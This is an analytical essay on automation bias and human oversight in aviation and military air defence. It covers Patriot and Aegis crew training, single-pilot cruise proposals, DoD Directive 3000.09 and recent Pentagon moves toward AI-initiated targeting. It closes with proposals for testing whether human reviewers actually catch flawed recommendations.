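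This is a promising result from a small experiment. Training of this kind has to resemble the failures operators will meet, but instructors can rehearse only the failures that someone has imagined. Too many rehearsed failures could also teach crews to distrust a system that is nearly always right. The Patriot crews needed practice with both false missile tracks and real missiles, because they had to respond differently to each.

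To counter the loss of manual skill, the FAA urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. In 2010, Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues had found that pilots' control of a simulated airliner was related to how much they had flown by hand very recently. Practice may therefore need to be frequent, although the pilots who flew by hand most may already have been better at it.

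Ordinary hand-flying mainly exercises control of the aircraft, a skill Casner's pilots had retained fairly well. They were weaker at navigation and diagnosis. Pilots have to practise navigation by switching off the flight management computer and working out their own position, and diagnosis by dealing with faulty instruments in a simulator. They also need a simulator to practise hand-flying at the height where Flight 447 got into trouble, because airliners there normally have to use the autopilot to hold their assigned level precisely. Since 2019 the FAA has required American airline pilots to train in recovering from full stalls, training that would have been directly relevant to the Air France crew.

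### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that how an organisation teaches people to use automation can matter as much as the equipment. One of its case studies compares the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems defend against aircraft and missiles and can engage targets automatically, but the Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system, while the Navy treated Aegis as a tool for carrying out the captain's decisions.

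Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes the Navy's method. An Aegis crew can write "doctrine statements", rules for how the system treats a track with a certain speed, height or direction. The crew adapts them to the ship's mission, and the captain decides when to activate them. A crew that has written the conditions for automatic firing should find it easier to predict what the system will do. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case, by contrast, had to rely on much broader criteria written by engineers.

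This method targets both automation bias and mode errors, but requires experienced people and time to plan. Better doctrine would have been of limited use to the Patriot's less experienced crews unless training and staffing had also changed.

The comparison is also weaker than an experiment, because the two systems work in different surroundings and there are too few mistaken shootdowns to compare their rates. The Navy's approach may protect a crew from trusting the machine too much, but it does not prevent the crew's own mistakes. The crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, misread correct data. In December 2024, the month after the report came out, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both of the jet's crew survived, and the Navy's investigators later criticised the captain's decision to fire.

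### One pilot at the controls

Airlines could undo one of these protections by using automation to reduce the crew. On long flights, three or four pilots now take turns so that two are always at the controls. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, an airliner would carry only two pilots, and one would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested.

In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study of the proposal to let one pilot fly alone while the other rests. EASA concluded that no one could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe, with present cockpits, as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying alone might fall ill or become drowsy, and would have nobody to check their actions. The resting pilot would need time to wake fully before taking over. If the pilot flying alone went to the toilet, nobody would be at the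 controls.

The proposal's supporters have not proved it safe, though that does not prove it dangerous. Skitka's experimental finding that pairs monitored automation no better than individuals is not enough to prove it safe, because a second pilot also flies, talks to controllers and can take over from a sick colleague. A resting pilot may have little time to help in an emergency. On Flight 447, the captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already stalled and falling.

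A better cockpit could detect that a pilot was unwell and keep the aircraft stable for longer. It would have to keep the aircraft stable in the unusual conditions where autopilots now tend to disconnect.

### What the American rules require

The main American rule on automated weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current published version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires rigorous testing, and training and procedures suited to each system. A department summary adds that a weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions. Testing with many friendly aircraft in the sky might have exposed the Patriot's broad missile criteria before 2003.

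The directive uses three categories, which correspond roughly to the ten-level scale.

| Category | What the weapon does once activated | Nearest levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets that an operator has selected | Up to 5 | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, but an operator can stop it | 6 | Patriot in automatic mode |
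| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | 7 and above | An attack drone that finds its own target |

Officials and journalists more often speak of a person "in the loop", who must approve each action, or "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees a serious gap in the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, but wants the Pentagon to update its definitions while keeping their basic structure.

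The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the Pentagon released it. Senior officials must generally approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this requirement, an exemption that can cover the automatic modes of the Patriot and Aegis.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clarifying it. The phrase is vague because the supervision needed varies with the situation. A few seconds may be appropriate when missiles are approaching a ship, but would be reckless for an attack on a building in a town. Any single minimum would either stop the ship's crew from defending it in time or permit the reckless attack.

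Even so, an officer cannot tell from the phrase what to do at the console. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, compares the wordings that Australia's partners use and offers five draft procedures for units. Such procedures could specify who checks the age of the data and when an operator must stop.

Another gap is that the directive excludes automated systems that are not weapons. The Maven Smart System recommends targets, but people order the attack and a separate weapon carries it out. A rule on autonomous weapons can therefore fail to cover the software that selects which targets people see.

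In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), which dates the memorandum to 5 June, thinks it could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. By that date, the update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October.

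### The case for speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of using imperfect AI. The Pentagon's doctrine for choosing targets has moved in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision that the military approved in April without announcing it. The revision describes an expected shift from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future war and opponents' advances in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

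The military's argument is strong for defence against missiles and drones. If a person cannot approve each interception before the missile arrives, requiring approval means accepting that some missiles will hit. Hegseth applied similar reasoning in a 28 September memo on counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment, and lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The memo does not change the rules for using the equipment in operations.

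The memo also tells the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time, but it could miss new risks if "the same use" is defined too broadly. The Patriot's automatic logic, for example, became riskier when the Army used it among friendly aircraft, even where the software worked as intended.

The US military plans to use more automation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a 30 September memo outlining plans for a separate autonomous warfare command by October 2027. Army guidance issued the next day calls for faster fielding of autonomous firing systems and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year.

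The doctrine says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report, adds that the doctrine warns against excessive reliance on AI output without human oversight. But monitoring actions that AI starts is the job Bainbridge thought people could not do well. To follow the warning, operators would have to overcome this difficulty, which the proposed arrangement makes worse.

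### Whether approval amounts to control

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement describes present practice, so it does not contradict the doctrine's predictions. Critics object that the statement does not establish how much the human contributes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

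The experiments support them. An officer who reads the software's label and presses a key satisfies a rule that requires approval, even without checking anything. People approved the attack on Minab based on an incorrect record.

Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that machines should inform decisions to kill but not make them. Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude or the open ocean, but not in close combat among civilians, where a soldier has to infer what people intend.

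His own story shows that human judgement can fail even with several sources and well-trained people, so it cannot show that a person would make fewer mistakes than a machine. His distinction between environments, which resembles Schaffner's, is the stronger part of his case. It would allow automatic defence against missiles at sea but require a person to examine a possible target in a city.

The same distinction limits the argument for speed. An officer may have less than 90 seconds to respond to a missile, but there is more time to assess a building that has stood in one place for years, unless commanders impose a deadline. Faster attacks can still have military value, particularly on the first day of a war, which is a reason to prepare and check the target list earlier.

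A stronger rule would require evidence that checks were done, and could make a civilian-harm review compulsory for certain targets. It would need staff to carry it out. The Pentagon's inspector general examined the department's civilian-harm work in May 2026, after cuts to the staff who did it.

Commanders could also test whether reviewers catch bad recommendations. Airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a fictional weapon into an X-ray image to see whether the screener notices. A targeting unit could similarly run exercises that include recommendations with known errors, such as an old image or a school marked as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they rejected 6 of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 30 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 54 percent. The unit would therefore need to run many tests.

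Reviewers would probably be more careful in an exercise than in a war, so commanders would want to run some of the tests during real planning, with a reliable way to remove every false target before anyone could attack it. The tests would also need to include correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every error but fail to defend a ship under missile attack.
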